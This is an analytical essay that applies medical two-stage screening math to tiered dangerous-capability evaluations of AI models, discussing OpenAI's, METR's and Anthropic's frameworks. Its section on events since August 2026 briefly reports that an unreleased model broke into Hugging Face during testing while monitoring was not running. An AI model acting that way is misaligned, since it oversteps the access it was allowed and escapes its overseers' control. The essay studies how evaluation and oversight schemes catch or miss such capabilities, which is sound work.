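# Two-stage screening in medicine and statistics as a model for tiered AI capability testing

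## What a two-stage screen is and how AI laboratories use one

Two-stage screening looks for something rare in a large group when the accurate test is impractical to give to everyone. England's bowel cancer screening programme is a familiar example. Every two years it posts a home kit to people aged 50 to 74, who send back a stool sample, and a laboratory measures the blood in it. The programme offers a colonoscopy, a camera examination of the bowel, to anyone whose result reaches a set threshold, which England has been changing. Everyone else waits for the next kit. The stool test is cheap but fairly crude, since haemorrhoids also bleed and some cancers don't. A colonoscopy requires a trained specialist and unpleasant preparation, and it carries a small risk of injury.

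Leading AI companies face a similar problem. Before they release a model, they want to know whether it could help someone do things like build a biological weapon or break into well-defended computer systems. They can run automated tests on every model, but they can't have specialists spend weeks trying to get dangerous help out of each one, so they tend to reserve the specialists for models that seem to need them. The automated test is the screen, and the specialists' work is the expert test. Medicine and statistics have decades of practice in designing such schemes, and some of it applies to AI testing.

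### Measuring how good a test is

A small example with invented figures is enough for the vocabulary. A developer has 100 cases to check, each case being one model in one area of risk. Ten of them are truly over the capability threshold, the level of dangerous ability at which the developer says it must have stronger safeguards. The cheap screen costs 1 unit per case and gives these results:

| Invented figures | Truly over the threshold | Truly under the threshold | Total |
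|---|---|---|---|
| Positive on the cheap screen | 9 | 18 | 27 |
| Negative on the cheap screen | 1 | 72 | 73 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

The columns give the two figures people usually quote for a test. Sensitivity is the share of cases truly over the threshold that test positive, here 9 of 10, or 0.90. Specificity is the share of cases truly under the threshold that test negative, here 72 of 90, or 0.80. The one case in the lower left is a false negative, or miss, and the 18 in the upper right are false positives.

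A developer holding a test result needs the rows instead, because it sees the result and not the truth. The positive predictive value is the chance that a positive case really is over the threshold: 9 of 27, or 33%. The negative predictive value is the chance that a negative case really is under it: 72 of 73, or 98.6%. Both depend on the prior probability, the chance before any testing that a case is over the threshold, which is 10% here. Writing p for the prior probability, Se for sensitivity and Sp for specificity:

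- Positive predictive value = Se × p / [Se × p + (1 − Sp) × (1 − p)]
- Negative predictive value = Sp × (1 − p) / [Sp × (1 − p) + (1 − Se) × p]

If the prior, p, rises from 10% to 50% and the test stays the same, the positive predictive value rises to 82% and the negative predictive value falls to 89%. One negative in nine is then a miss, compared with one in 73 before. In bowel screening the prior moves slowly, because the rate of cancer in people of a given age changes little from year to year. In AI it can change a lot between model generations, so a negative result that was reassuring for last year's models may be much less reassuring for this year's, even if the screen's sensitivity hasn't changed.

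A case goes on to the expert test if its score on the cheap screen is at or above the cut-off. Lowering the cut-off catches more of the true cases but also sends more harmless ones to the expert test.

All of this assumes that someone knows which column each case belongs in. The best available method for finding out is called the reference standard. For bowel cancer, it is colonoscopy with laboratory examination of any tissue removed, though this still misses some growths. AI developers have no reference standard as good as this. The closest they have is the expert test itself, which in the invented example has a sensitivity of 0.90, a specificity of 0.95 and a cost of 50 units.

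### Why expert testing is scarce

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model can do something seriously harmful, or help a person do it. The cheapest may be just a set of questions. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, suggests several in its template policy, *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*. One is ProtocolQA, a multiple-choice test about laboratory protocols on which human experts score 79%. Two OpenAI models from 2024, o1-preview and GPT-4o, scored 73.1% and 57.4%. A computer can mark such a test in minutes and repeat it for every new version of a model. But a model that nearly matches experts on multiple-choice questions may still be poor help to a beginner whose cell culture has died, and METR accepts that simple benchmarks only approximate the abilities that matter.

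The expensive evaluations measure those abilities more directly. In expert red-teaming, specialists try to obtain harmful help from the model and judge what they get. In an uplift trial, researchers compare people who have the model with people who don't. METR suggests giving technically trained non-experts safe tasks that resemble the steps of making a weapon, and measuring how much the model changes their performance.

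Such work is slow, and more money would only partly fix that. Few people know enough about biological weapons to judge a model's advice on them, and those who do have other jobs. A wet-lab study, in which participants do real laboratory work, takes as long as its experiments do, and participants who have learned the procedure can't serve as novices in the next trial. Secrecy also limits testing. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) warns that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting. And the developer may have a newer model ready before the study of the old one is finished. The invented 50-to-1 ratio between the two tests represents all these constraints, and it is probably too low for a wet-lab trial compared with a question set.

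### OpenAI's scalable evaluations and deep dives

OpenAI uses this framework to decide when a model needs extra protection. The second version, dated 15 April 2025, has the clearest two-tier structure of the published examples. It covers three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and the ability of AI to speed up AI research. In each area, OpenAI sets two capability thresholds, High and Critical. A model is High in biology, for instance, if it gives people with only a basic technical background meaningfully more help in creating known threats than the tools of 2021 did. A model that reaches High needs safeguards before release, while one that reaches Critical needs them during development as well. Until OpenAI has specified the safeguards for Critical models, its rule is to halt further development.

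Before running any tests, OpenAI uses a judgement about prior probability to choose which deployments to screen, much as a bowel screening programme uses age to choose people. It selects deployments with "a plausible chance" of reaching a threshold that its existing safeguards don't already address. These include every frontier model the company plans to release and any large enough change to an old model, such as publishing its weights (the numbers that make up the trained system). A smaller model derived from one already found to be under the High threshold ordinarily needs no additional safety measures, unless there is reason to suspect a significant jump in ability.

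Every covered model then goes through what OpenAI calls scalable evaluations, which are automated tests of proxies for the dangerous ability. OpenAI sets a cut-off for each test in advance, called an "indicative threshold". Performance at this level is a sign that the model may have reached the capability threshold. The second tier consists of "deep dives", which can include expert red-teaming, consultations with specialists, wet-lab studies, assessments by independent evaluators, or anything else that the company's Safety Advisory Group asks for. This group of OpenAI leaders receives the automated test results in a Capabilities Report and recommends what to do next. The company's leadership makes the final decision, and a board committee oversees it.

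If no automated test has reached its indicative threshold, the group may conclude that the model lacks High or Critical capability and recommend no further action. It may instead ask for a deep dive, because OpenAI's only condition for one is that the group needs more evidence.

After a positive result, the group may immediately determine that the model has crossed the threshold and recommend the corresponding safeguards, or it may first ask for a deep dive, which the procedure does not require. The procedure provides for a finding of "not crossed" only where the automated results were negative. But OpenAI bases the determination on "holistic judgment" of all the evidence, including how sound the tests were, so the group could presumably disregard a positive result from a faulty test.

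OpenAI's procedure is looser than bowel screening, where a fixed cutoff determines who is offered a colonoscopy. Some looseness is reasonable, because automated tests of AI are new and a committee that can see a test is broken should be free to ignore it. But it also means that nobody can work out the accuracy of the whole scheme from the accuracy of its parts. With a fixed rule, the share of dangerous cases that reach the expert test is the sensitivity of the first screen. Under OpenAI's procedure, that share also depends on how often the committee overrides the screen in each direction, which outsiders cannot estimate.

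OpenAI says its evaluations should give "high precision and high recall". Precision and recall are the computer science terms for positive predictive value and sensitivity. The part of the framework on measuring capabilities sets no target figure for either. A developer would struggle to get both from one cheap test while dangerous models are rare, as the 33% in the invented table suggests.

OpenAI uses two tiers so that testing can keep up with its models. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the post that announced version 2, explains that advances in reasoning let the company improve models more often, sometimes without a major new training run. According to the post, the experts also make sure that the automated tests are "measuring the right things", which is a different use of a deep dive from following up one suspicious model. Finding out what an automated screen misses requires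 giving the expert test to some models that passed it, so a scheme that gives the expert test only to models the screen flags can't do this. OpenAI describes its deep dives as "periodic", but its rules on measurement set no schedule for them and don't require any share of the models that pass the screen to receive one.

OpenAI's later *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets its obligations under Californian and European law, is more careful about what the first tier can prove. It notes that some evaluations can help rule out that a model has reached a threshold, but that a high score on them doesn't establish that it has. Doctors use many screening tests this way. For the first screen in the table, 98.6% of negatives are right, but two in three positives are wrong. The framework also counts smaller disasters, with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage from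 one incident, while the Preparedness Framework counts those with thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. For harmful manipulation, such as influence operations, OpenAI doubts that testing before release is the best approach and relies more on monitoring afterwards.

### What has changed since August 2026

In the summer of 2026, a model called Astra was a difficult test for the framework. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical capability in cybersecurity, based on expert assessments and internal evaluations from the preceding few days. After gathering more evidence and running further evaluations, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, that the model did meet the Critical threshold, the first it had placed there. The process had two stages,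 but they don't neatly match a cheap test followed by an expensive one, because experts contributed to the first announcement and that announcement already had consequences (precautionary classifications like this one are discussed later).

Between those two dates, on 18 August, OpenAI said it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that the company no longer thought the document, most of which dated from December 2023, suited the systems it was building. The two causes were Astra and an unreleased model that had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during testing. OpenAI's new monitoring was not running on the unreleased model because, according to chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, the company had underestimated what the model could do.

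Whatever caused that underestimate, it had the effect of a miss. People believed a system was weaker than it was, so it went without the safeguards it needed. This happened before release, when a deployment screen would not yet have been due.

Constantin also reports that the remedy, monitoring, adds roughly 20% to the computing cost. OpenAI now requires it for all reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on models at or above the level of one called Sol. A screening calculation needs the costs of both tests and safeguards, and this figure covers only safeguards. If a model turns out not to have needed the monitoring, the extra 20% is roughly the cost of the false positive. The invented example sets the cost of unneeded safeguards at 500 units and the cost of a miss at 5,000.

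Version 2 still appears to be the current text of the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI judged Astra by it on 1 September and linked to the April 2025 announcement. The governance framework published in May does not replace it, as OpenAI (2026) then called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. OpenAI has since published material on earlier stages of a model's life. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September), OpenAI argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, and adds that it is working on a framework to codify the practice. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November) divides protection into three stages: isolated computing environments during research, alignment tests and close monitoring during internal use, and defences against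 misuse at external release.

If laboratories do start testing models during training, the first-stage screen will matter more, because a training run produces many intermediate versions of a model and no laboratory could assemble a panel of experts for each one.

### METR's template and Anthropic's policy

METR wrote its template for developers whose models are well behind the best, and it is closer to a medical programme than OpenAI's procedure is. The developer sets a cut-off score for each of several inexpensive benchmarks, some of which test general ability and others abilities more closely related to the danger. The model must score below every cut-off. It must also have had no special training on chemical or biological data. Such training works like a risk factor in medicine, which counts without any test. If any of these conditions isn't met, the developer must begin more intensive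 evaluations, without a committee first deciding whether they are worth doing.

Counting a model as positive when any one test is positive makes a screen more sensitive and less specific. Suppose two benchmarks each have a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.80 (invented figures), and their errors are independent. Together they catch 99% of models over the threshold (1 − 0.10 × 0.10) but clear only 64% of those under it (0.80 × 0.80). Real benchmarks overlap a good deal, so the gain in sensitivity and the loss in specificity would both be smaller. The trade is a good one for a developer that expects its models to stay well below the cut-offs, since false positives should be few.

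At the second tier, METR reverses the burden of proof. The evaluators look for tasks that any model with the dangerous ability would be able to do, and try to show that this model can't do them even after a determined effort. If they can't rule the ability out, the developer must put the safeguards in place or halt. A third party helps make the final decision.

The weak point in METR's example is that it bases its cut-offs on the leading models of early 2024. METR reasons that a model weaker than those is safe with respect to catastrophic risk. A developer who used these cut-offs today would send nearly every serious general-purpose model on to the second stage. The developer might want to raise the cut-offs as the leading models improve, but METR's inference relied on the early-2024 models being safe. Trailing the best models is less reassuring once OpenAI has placed one of them at its Critical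 level. METR also cautions that the second-tier measures in the template may be inadequate for developers of the most advanced models.

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, instead used its first tier to screen for change since the last thorough examination. Under version 2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, of October 2024, a preliminary assessment established whether a model was "notably more capable" than the last one to have had a comprehensive assessment, based on automated tests or the time that had passed. If so, a comprehensive assessment followed. Otherwise, Anthropic required no further testing. This kind of screen can only be as good as the last comprehensive assessment, because a false negative there would carry over to every later model that seemed only slightly better. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, and version 3 centres on two kinds of document, Risk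 Reports and Frontier Safety Roadmaps.

### Elicitation

All of these procedures include elicitation, a step with no equivalent in the stool test. Elicitation means getting a model to perform at its best, through prompts, tools, more computing power or further training. The same model can fail a task when asked plainly and succeed when given better instructions and a program that lets it run code and check its own work. OpenAI therefore evaluates its models at their highest-capability settings, using a version that almost never refuses on safety grounds and the best supporting software available at the time. If it plans to publish the weights, it also gives the model extra training. It still regards the result of any one attempt as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling", because people keep finding better methods after the test is over. METR asks for the kind of effort that a malicious actor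 with full access to the model might make.

Medical results also depend partly on how the test is done. A hurried colonoscopy finds fewer growths than a careful one. But the examination doesn't change how many growths are there, and the laboratory's methods don't change how much blood is in a stool sample, whereas a better-worded prompt can change how well an AI model performs.

For an AI model, a test's sensitivity of 0.90 applies only to a given level of effort to elicit the capability. With less effort, the same questions might flag six of the same ten dangerous models instead of nine. The developer would see only that fewer models were flagged, which would look like good news. Nearly every method that medicine and statistics have for setting cut-offs, weighing errors and timing the next test relies on a fixed accuracy figure. Which of those methods still work when the tested property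 has to be elicited?

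## Calculating what two tests in series catch, miss and cost

The simplest of those methods is to calculate the results of two tests in series, where only cases that are positive on the first test go on to the second. This works for AI as long as the developer repeats the calculation whenever the elicitation effort changes.

### The series rule

A case over the capability threshold must test positive twice before the developer adds safeguards. Write Se₁ for the sensitivity of the first test, and Se₂ for the sensitivity of the second among the over-threshold cases that reach it. Then:

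- Combined sensitivity = Se₁ × Se₂

A case under the threshold gets unneeded safeguards only if both tests are wrong about it. A test's false positive rate is 1 minus its specificity, so, again taking the second test's figure among the cases that reach it:

- Combined specificity = 1 − (1 − Sp₁) × (1 − Sp₂)

In the invented example, both tests have a sensitivity of 0.90, so the pair's sensitivity is 0.90 × 0.90, or 0.81. Their specificities are 0.80 and 0.95, so the pair's specificity is 1 − 0.20 × 0.05, or 0.99. The pair therefore raises fewer false alarms than either test alone but misses more true cases.

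The expert test cannot recover a case that the screen missed, because that case never reaches it. Even with a perfect expert test, the combined sensitivity would be only 0.90. *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* (Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues, 2024) notes that in medicine, too, a first test with poor sensitivity can make a sequence perform poorly even when the last test is excellent. Adding stages lowers sensitivity further, as *Is Group Testing Ready for Prime-time in Disease Identification?* (2020) warns about blood-testing schemes with several rounds. A third test with a sensitivity of 0.90 would lower the invented scheme's sensitivity to 0.73.

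In *Two-test algorithms for infectious disease diagnosis*, Pokharel, White and colleagues (2022) modelled a rapid Covid antigen test (sensitivity 70%, specificity 97%) followed by a laboratory PCR test (90% and 98%) for those who tested positive. Together, the two tests had a sensitivity of 63% and a specificity of 99.94%. Among 100,000 hospital patients, 20,000 of them infected, the pair would have produced 48 false positives, against 1,600 for PCR alone, and used 16,400 PCR tests instead of 100,000. But it would have missed 7,400 infected people, against 2,000 for PCR alone.

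Reversing the order of the tests would raise the total cost without changing these accuracy figures, which is why the cheap test goes first. The first test should also be the one that misses the fewest cases. *Time for a diagnostic sea-change*, which discusses tests for neglected tropical diseases, describes the usual arrangement as a highly sensitive test followed by a highly specific one, and HIV testing is the best-known example. The invented cheap screen is no more sensitive than the expert test behind it, which is a serious drawback because the cases it misses never reach the expert test.

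### The invented example in full

The cheap screen refers 27 of the 100 cases to the experts, 9 of them truly over the threshold and 18 under it. On average over many such batches, the expert test catches 90% of the 9, or 8.1, and wrongly flags 5% of the 18, or 0.9. Together the two tests miss 1.9 cases that are over the threshold, 1 at the screen and 0.9 at the expert test.

A case that is positive on both tests has a 90% probability of being over the threshold, up from 33% after the screen alone. Among the cases that the experts clear, 5% are over the threshold, compared with only 1.4% of those that the screen cleared. A negative from the experts is stronger evidence than a negative from the screen, but the experts examined only cases that the screen had flagged, 33% of which were over the threshold. A developer who worries less about a model the experts passed than about one they never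 examined may therefore be wrong about which is more likely to be over the threshold.

The costs of the scheme, all in invented units, are:

- cheap screens: 100 × 1 = 100
- expert tests: 27 × 50 = 1,350
- misses: 1.9 × 5,000 = 9,500
- unneeded safeguards: 0.9 × 500 = 450

Using the screen as a gate therefore costs 11,400 units in total. Giving the expert test to all 100 cases would cost 5,000 for testing, 5,000 for the 1 miss and 2,250 for 4.5 false positives, a total of 12,250. The gate is cheaper by 850 units, or 7%, because it saves 3,550 on testing and 1,800 on safeguards but adds 4,500 for extra misses.

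This margin is thin and depends on the cost of a miss. The gate saves 5,350 units before counting misses but lets through 0.9 more dangerous cases, so the two schemes break even when a miss costs 5,350 ÷ 0.9, or about 5,940 units. Above that, it is cheaper to have experts test everything. The assumed cost of 5,000 is only 16% below the break-even point, and nobody can estimate the cost of an undetected bioweapons capability to within 16%, and probably not even to within a factor of ten.

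If a miss costs 50,000 units, the gate costs 96,900 in total, compared with 57,250 for expert-testing everything. The gate still saves about 5,300 on tests and safeguards. With a screen of sensitivity s, it loses 9 × (1 − s) of the nine cases that the expert test would have caught. At 50,000 each, those losses stay below the savings only if s is at least 98.8%. This threshold assumes that specificity stays at 0.80, but specificity would fall if the developer raised sensitivity by lowering the cut-off.

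### When both tests miss the same cases

These totals assume that the two tests make their mistakes independently, but often they don't. Two tests are conditionally dependent if, among cases that are all over the threshold (or all under it), one test's result helps to predict the other's. According to *Aggregating multiple test results to improve medical decision-making*, researchers commonly assume independence because it simplifies the mathematics, and manufacturers typically don't report how their tests depend on one another.

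The series rule still holds when the two tests' errors are dependent, but Se₂ must then be the expert test's sensitivity among only the dangerous cases that reach it. Each test in the invented example misses one dangerous case in ten. If both miss the same case, the expert test catches all nine that reach it, and the combined sensitivity is 0.90. If they always miss different cases, the expert test catches eight of the nine, and the combined sensitivity is 0.80. Assuming independence gives 0.81, close to the minimum, so a developer who assumes it will usually overstate how much sensitivity the gate loses.

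But two negatives are weaker evidence when both tests miss the same cases. Suppose the screen clears a case, and the developer then runs the expert test on it and gets another negative. If the tests are independent, the chance that the case is over the threshold falls from 1 in 73 to about 1 in 685. If both tests miss the same cases, the chance stays at about 1 in 69, so the 50 units spent on the expert test add almost no information.

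Measured correlations are lacking for AI, so the argument for dependence rests on how developers build the tests. An automated hacking test and an expert red team may run the model inside the same program, and if that program cuts off long commands, the model will fail in both. Specialists may start from the prompts that engineers wrote for the question set. Refusals can also affect both stages. A model that refuses to answer biology questions gets a low score on the screen, and if it also refuses the experts, they may record a second negative that doesn't reflect what the model knows. OpenAI tests versions that almost never refuse, which removes this cause if it uses them at both stages.

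Two tests can also each tend to miss the cases the other catches. A PCR test for Covid works early in an infection and an antibody test works weeks later, when the virus may be gone, so requiring both to be positive would miss many people. Something similar could happen with AI if the screen measures textbook knowledge and the expert test measures skill with tools, because some models may have enough of one to be dangerous but little of the other.

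A developer that plans to give its experts better tools, or a version of the model that doesn't refuse, should make that improvement to the screen first, or to both tests together. If it improves only the expert test, that test could catch models it used to miss, but the old screen will still clear many of them, so they will never get the better test.

Dependence between the two tests on harmless models also adds false positives. If the screen and the expert test tend to wrongly flag the same models, the gate's false positives rise from 0.9 towards 4.5, the number the expert test would produce alone.

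### Acting on either positive

The opposite rule treats a case as positive if either test is positive. Its formulas mirror the series rule, assuming independence:

- Combined sensitivity = 1 − (1 − Se₁) × (1 − Se₂)
- Combined specificity = Sp₁ × Sp₂

METR's template combines its cheap benchmarks this way. A developer could also apply the rule across the two stages, by immediately adding safeguards to every case the screen flags and sending the rest to the experts. In the invented example, this gives a sensitivity of 0.99 and a specificity of 0.76. OpenAI's procedure allows something similar at the Safety Advisory Group's discretion.

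The table compares the schemes. The last column still uses the higher loss assigned to a miss, but is calculated on the assumption that both tests miss the same dangerous case.

| Invented figures | Misses if independent | False positives | Testing cost | Total, miss = 5,000 | Total, miss = 50,000 | Total, miss = 50,000, same case missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Series (screen as gate) | 1.9 | 0.9 | 1,450 | 11,400 | 96,900 | 51,900 |
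| Expert test for all | 1.0 | 4.5 | 5,000 | 12,250 | 57,250 | 57,250 |
| Either test positive | 0.1 | 21.6 | 3,750 | 15,050 | 19,550 | 64,550 |
| Safeguards for all, no tests | 0 | 90 | 0 | 45,000 | 45,000 | 45,000 |

If the tests are independent, the gate is cheapest when a miss costs less than about 5,940 units, expert-testing everything is cheapest from there to about 8,110, and the either-positive rule is cheapest above that. The rule's large apparent advantage at 50,000 comes entirely from the second test catching cases the first one missed. If it catches none of them, the either-positive rule becomes the most expensive of the four options, and adding safeguards to every model without testing becomes the cheapest.

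In *Double faecal immunochemical testing in patients with symptoms suspicious of colorectal cancer* (2023), Gerrard, Maeda and colleagues measured how often a second stool test finds a cancer that the first missed. They followed patients in Edinburgh who completed two kits, typically about two weeks apart. The hospital investigated everyone whatever the results, so the researchers could count the cancers that the kits missed. The first test found 82 of the 88 cancers among 2,637 patients. The second found 3 of the remaining 6, so counting a patient as positive if either test was positive gave a sensitivity of 96.6%. Requiring both tests to be positive would have found only 75 of the cancers.

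The two tests tended to miss the same cancers. The second test was positive in 75 of the 82 cancers that the first had found (91%), but in only 3 of the 6 that the first had missed. If the tests were independent, the second should have caught about five of those six. Adding it found 3 more cancers but lowered specificity from 78.6% to 71.2%, which meant investigating roughly 190 more people without cancer. Gerrard and colleagues attributed the changing results to intermittent bleeding, which a repeat test can catch. A cancer that hardly bleeds will probably be missed both times, much as a model that always refuses will fail both evaluations.

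Six missed cancers is a very small sample, and results from other studies vary. In an Oxford dataset that Fanshawe and colleagues analysed, the first test found 9 of 10 cancers. If the two tests' misses were independent, a repeat would have been expected to raise sensitivity from 0.900 to 0.990, but the second test missed the same cancer and sensitivity stayed at 0.900. In a larger review, *Repeat Faecal Immunochemical Testing for Colorectal Cancer Detection*, Gerrard, Garau and colleagues (2024) found five studies in which the first test had missed cancers at the same cut-off. The second test caught at least half of the missed cancers in four of those studies, and none of the four missed cancers in the fifth. A developer without its own data might do better to assume that a second test catches half of what the first misses than to assume that the tests miss independently.

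The screening programme in Newfoundland and Labrador uses the either-positive rule only within its first stage. *One Versus Two Fecal Immunochemical Tests* (McGrath, Antle and colleagues, 2026) reports that each person provides two samples, and the programme arranges a colonoscopy if either is positive. Over five years it received 84,489 completed kits, and 12.1% of people were positive. An extra false positive at this stage leads to an unnecessary colonoscopy, but not to cancer treatment.

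AI developers could copy this. Suppose the invented developer runs two different cheap screens and refers any case that is positive on either. If the screens' errors are independent, referrals rise from 27 to about 42, but the total cost falls from 11,400 to about 8,580 because the pair misses far fewer dangerous cases. If the second screen catches only half of the dangerous cases that the first missed, as in Edinburgh, the total cost still falls, to about 10,360. At 1 unit per case, a second screen that fails in different ways from the first is probably the best purchase in the example.

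### Dorfman's pooled blood tests

Statisticians were designing two-stage tests by the 1940s. During the Second World War, the United States tested every man called up for military service for syphilis, using a separate blood test for each. Dorfman (1943), in *The Detection of Defective Members of Large Populations*, proposed mixing the blood of several men and testing the mixture. If it was negative, that one test would clear the whole group. If it was positive, the laboratory would test each man separately, using blood kept from his original sample.

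The saving follows from a short calculation. With k men in a group, the pooled test costs each man's share, 1/k of a test. If a proportion p of men are infected, and infections are independent, the chance that nobody in the group is infected is (1 − p)^k. Otherwise every man needs a test of his own. The expected number of tests per man is therefore:

- 1/k + 1 − (1 − p)^k

At p = 0.01 and k = 11, this comes to 0.09 + 0.10, or about 0.20, so the laboratory runs about a fifth of the tests it would need to test everyone individually. The saving shrinks as the disease becomes more common. When 10% are infected, the best group size is 4 and the laboratory still needs 59% of the tests. At 30%, the method saves almost nothing. It remains in use. *Revisiting nested group testing procedures* (2016) reports that the American Red Cross screens donated blood for HIV and hepatitis this way.

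Dorfman left test errors out of his calculation. Pikovski and Bentele (2020) included them in *Pooling of coronavirus tests under unknown prevalence* and found that the sensitivity of the pooled procedure is the square of the single test's. This follows the series rule, since an infected sample has to test positive once in the pool and once alone.

Mixing can also dilute an infected sample until the test no longer detects it. Dorfman thought the syphilis tests were sensitive enough for this not to matter. *Dorfman pooling enhances SARS-CoV-2 large-scale community testing efficiency* measured the effect for Covid and found that pools of 4 to 8 samples kept about 98% of the sensitivity of individual testing, while pools of 16 kept 84%. Pools of 16 caught only 40% of weakly positive samples.

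A developer could pool AI models by giving participants in an uplift trial access to four at once. If they did no better than people with none, the developer could clear all four. With the invented prior of 10%, this would take about 59 expert tests instead of 100 and cost about 2,960 units. The sensitivity would be 0.81, the same as using the cheap screen as a gate, which costs 1,450 units. Pooling would also cause dilution, because people who divide their time among four models may never learn to use any of them well. Pooling is therefore worse than a decent cheap screen in this example, though it might be worth trying in an area that has no decent screen.

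### Clearing a model family through its strongest member

In practice, developers test one model and use the result to clear its weaker relatives. Google found that Gemini 3 Pro reached none of the company's capability thresholds, which it calls critical capability levels. According to the *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card*, Google then relied on those results for Gemini 3 Flash, on the grounds that Flash is less capable. OpenAI uses similar reasoning in its rule for smaller models derived from one below its High threshold.

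This resembles Dorfman's method in that one negative result clears a group, and after a positive one the developer should test the members separately. It also avoids dilution, because the strongest model's results are not averaged with those of the weaker ones. But unlike a pooled blood sample, which includes blood from every man in the group, an evaluation of Gemini 3 Pro does not test Gemini 3 Flash, so the conclusion about Flash depends entirely on the claim that it is weaker.

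That claim is usually safe for general ability, but less so for one particular danger. A small model could outperform a larger relative in biology if the developer trained it on more biological data, which is why METR's template requires such training to be ruled out before a model is exempted. A newer small model may also have been trained with better methods than an older large one. The frontier safety section of Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite* model card begins with an evaluation of Gemini 3.1 Pro, which has a lower version number. The comparison may well hold there, but it needs evidence from tests close to the danger, not just a general ranking of the two models.

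The method also relies heavily on one result. If the expert test misses the strongest model, as the hypothetical test does in one case in ten, the developer clears that model and every dangerous model related to it. Testing each related model separately would give the developer more chances to notice the danger.

Clearing a family this way is reasonable when the strongest model falls well short of the threshold and its relatives are demonstrably weaker in the area of concern. The cheap screen can check the second condition at 1 unit per model, so there is little reason to skip it. If a supposedly weaker model scores as high as the one the experts examined, the developer should send it to the experts too.

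## Choosing the score that sends a model to expert testing

The hypothetical initial screen gives only a positive or negative result. Most real screens give a score, and someone has to decide what score sends a case to the expert test. That threshold determines both sensitivity and specificity, so a developer can make a good screen perform poorly by setting it badly, even if the questions stay the same.

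### The ROC curve

Suppose the invented screen gives scores from 0 to 100 and the developer has been using a cut-off of 60. The table divides the scores into four bands. The last column gives the total cost of the scheme if the developer sets the cut-off at the bottom of that row's band.

| Score (invented figures) | Share of over-threshold cases | Share of under-threshold cases | Likelihood ratio | Chance that a case in this band is over the threshold | Total cost per 100 cases |
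|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80–100 | 60% | 4% | 15 | 62.5% | 23,670 |
| 60–79 | 30% | 16% | 1.9 | 17% | 11,400 |
| 40–59 | 8% | 30% | 0.27 | 2.9% | 9,865 |
| 0–39 | 2% | 50% | 0.04 | 0.44% | 12,350 |

A cut-off of 60 refers the top two bands, which gives the familiar sensitivity of 0.90 and specificity of 0.80. Raising it to 80 gives 0.60 and 0.96, and lowering it to 40 gives 0.98 and 0.50. A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots every possible cut-off, with the false positive rate along the bottom and sensitivity up the side. It runs from the bottom left corner, where no case goes to the experts, to the top right, where every case does. A test no better than chance produces a straight diagonal, and a better test produces a curve that bulges further towards the top left. Changing the cut-off only selects a different point on the same curve, so improving the curve requires a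 better test or, for AI, better elicitation.

The likelihood ratio of a score is its frequency among cases above the threshold divided by its frequency among cases below the threshold. This ratio is also the slope of the ROC curve at that score. The curve flattens as the cut-off is lowered, so each further reduction adds less sensitivity per additional false positive.

### When a referral is worth its cost

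Lowering the cut-off makes sense for as long as the dangerous cases it adds are worth more than the harmless ones cost. Write C for the cost of a needless referral, B for the net benefit of a correct one and p for the prior probability. The developer should refer a case if:

- Likelihood ratio > [(1 − p) / p] × (C / B)

The first term on the right is the prior odds against the case being over the threshold, which are 9 to 1 in the invented example. A needless referral costs 50 units for the expert test plus a 5% chance of 500 units of unneeded safeguards, for an expected total of 75. A correct referral has a 90% chance of preventing a miss that would cost 5,000, so it is worth 4,500 minus the 50 for the test, or 4,450. The developer should therefore refer any case whose likelihood ratio is above 9 × 75 ÷ 4,450, or about 0.15. This is equivalent to referring any case that, after screening,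 has more than about a 1.7% probability of being over the threshold.

That is a very low bar. A case that tests negative on the screen still has a 1.4% chance (1 in 73) of being over the threshold, which is only just below that bar. If the loss from a miss were about 6,060 units instead of 5,000, the developer should send those cases to the experts too.

But 1.4% is an average over all the negatives, and the risk differs a good deal between score bands. Cases that score between 40 and 59 have a 2.9% chance of being over the threshold, so they should go to the experts, while cases below 40 have a 0.44% chance and should not. Moving the cut-off from 60 to 40 raises referrals from 27 to about 55 per 100 cases but lowers the total cost from 11,400 to 9,865. A developer that records only passes and fails won't have the scores it needs to discover this.

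The right cut-off depends as much on the prior probability that a model is dangerous as on the consequences of each kind of error. If a developer expects its next generation of models to be more dangerous, it should lower the cut-off in advance, even though the test hasn't changed.

Many studies ignore the costs and choose the cut-off with the highest Youden index, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus one. In the invented example, that cut-off is 60. Weighting sensitivity and specificity equally treats one correct referral as worth as many needless ones as there are harmless cases per dangerous case. That ratio is nine in the example, but the developer's own costs make a correct referral worth 59 needless ones.

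### The curve for bowel screening

Cancer is far rarer in bowel screening than danger is in the invented example, so equal weights move the cut-off in the opposite direction. In *The optimal cut‐off value in fit‐based colorectal cancer screening*, Njor, Andersen and colleagues (2021) followed 531,828 people who returned a usable stool test in Denmark between March 2014 and December 2015. The programme referred people above 100 nanograms of haemoglobin per millilitre of sample fluid (20 micrograms per gram of stool). The Youden index was highest at a cut-off of 45 ng/ml. Njor and colleagues pointed out that one percentage point of specificity meant about 5,000 unnecessary colonoscopies, while one point of sensitivity meant about 25 cancers. Weighting sensitivity and specificity equally therefore treats finding one cancer as worth around 200 unnecessary colonoscopies, and they left each programme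 to decide whether that was right.

At the actual cut-off of 100, doctors diagnosed cancer in 2,086 people with positive tests. Within 24 months, they also diagnosed it in 461 people with negative tests, whom the study counted as misses. Sensitivity was therefore 81.9%, and specificity was 93.7%.

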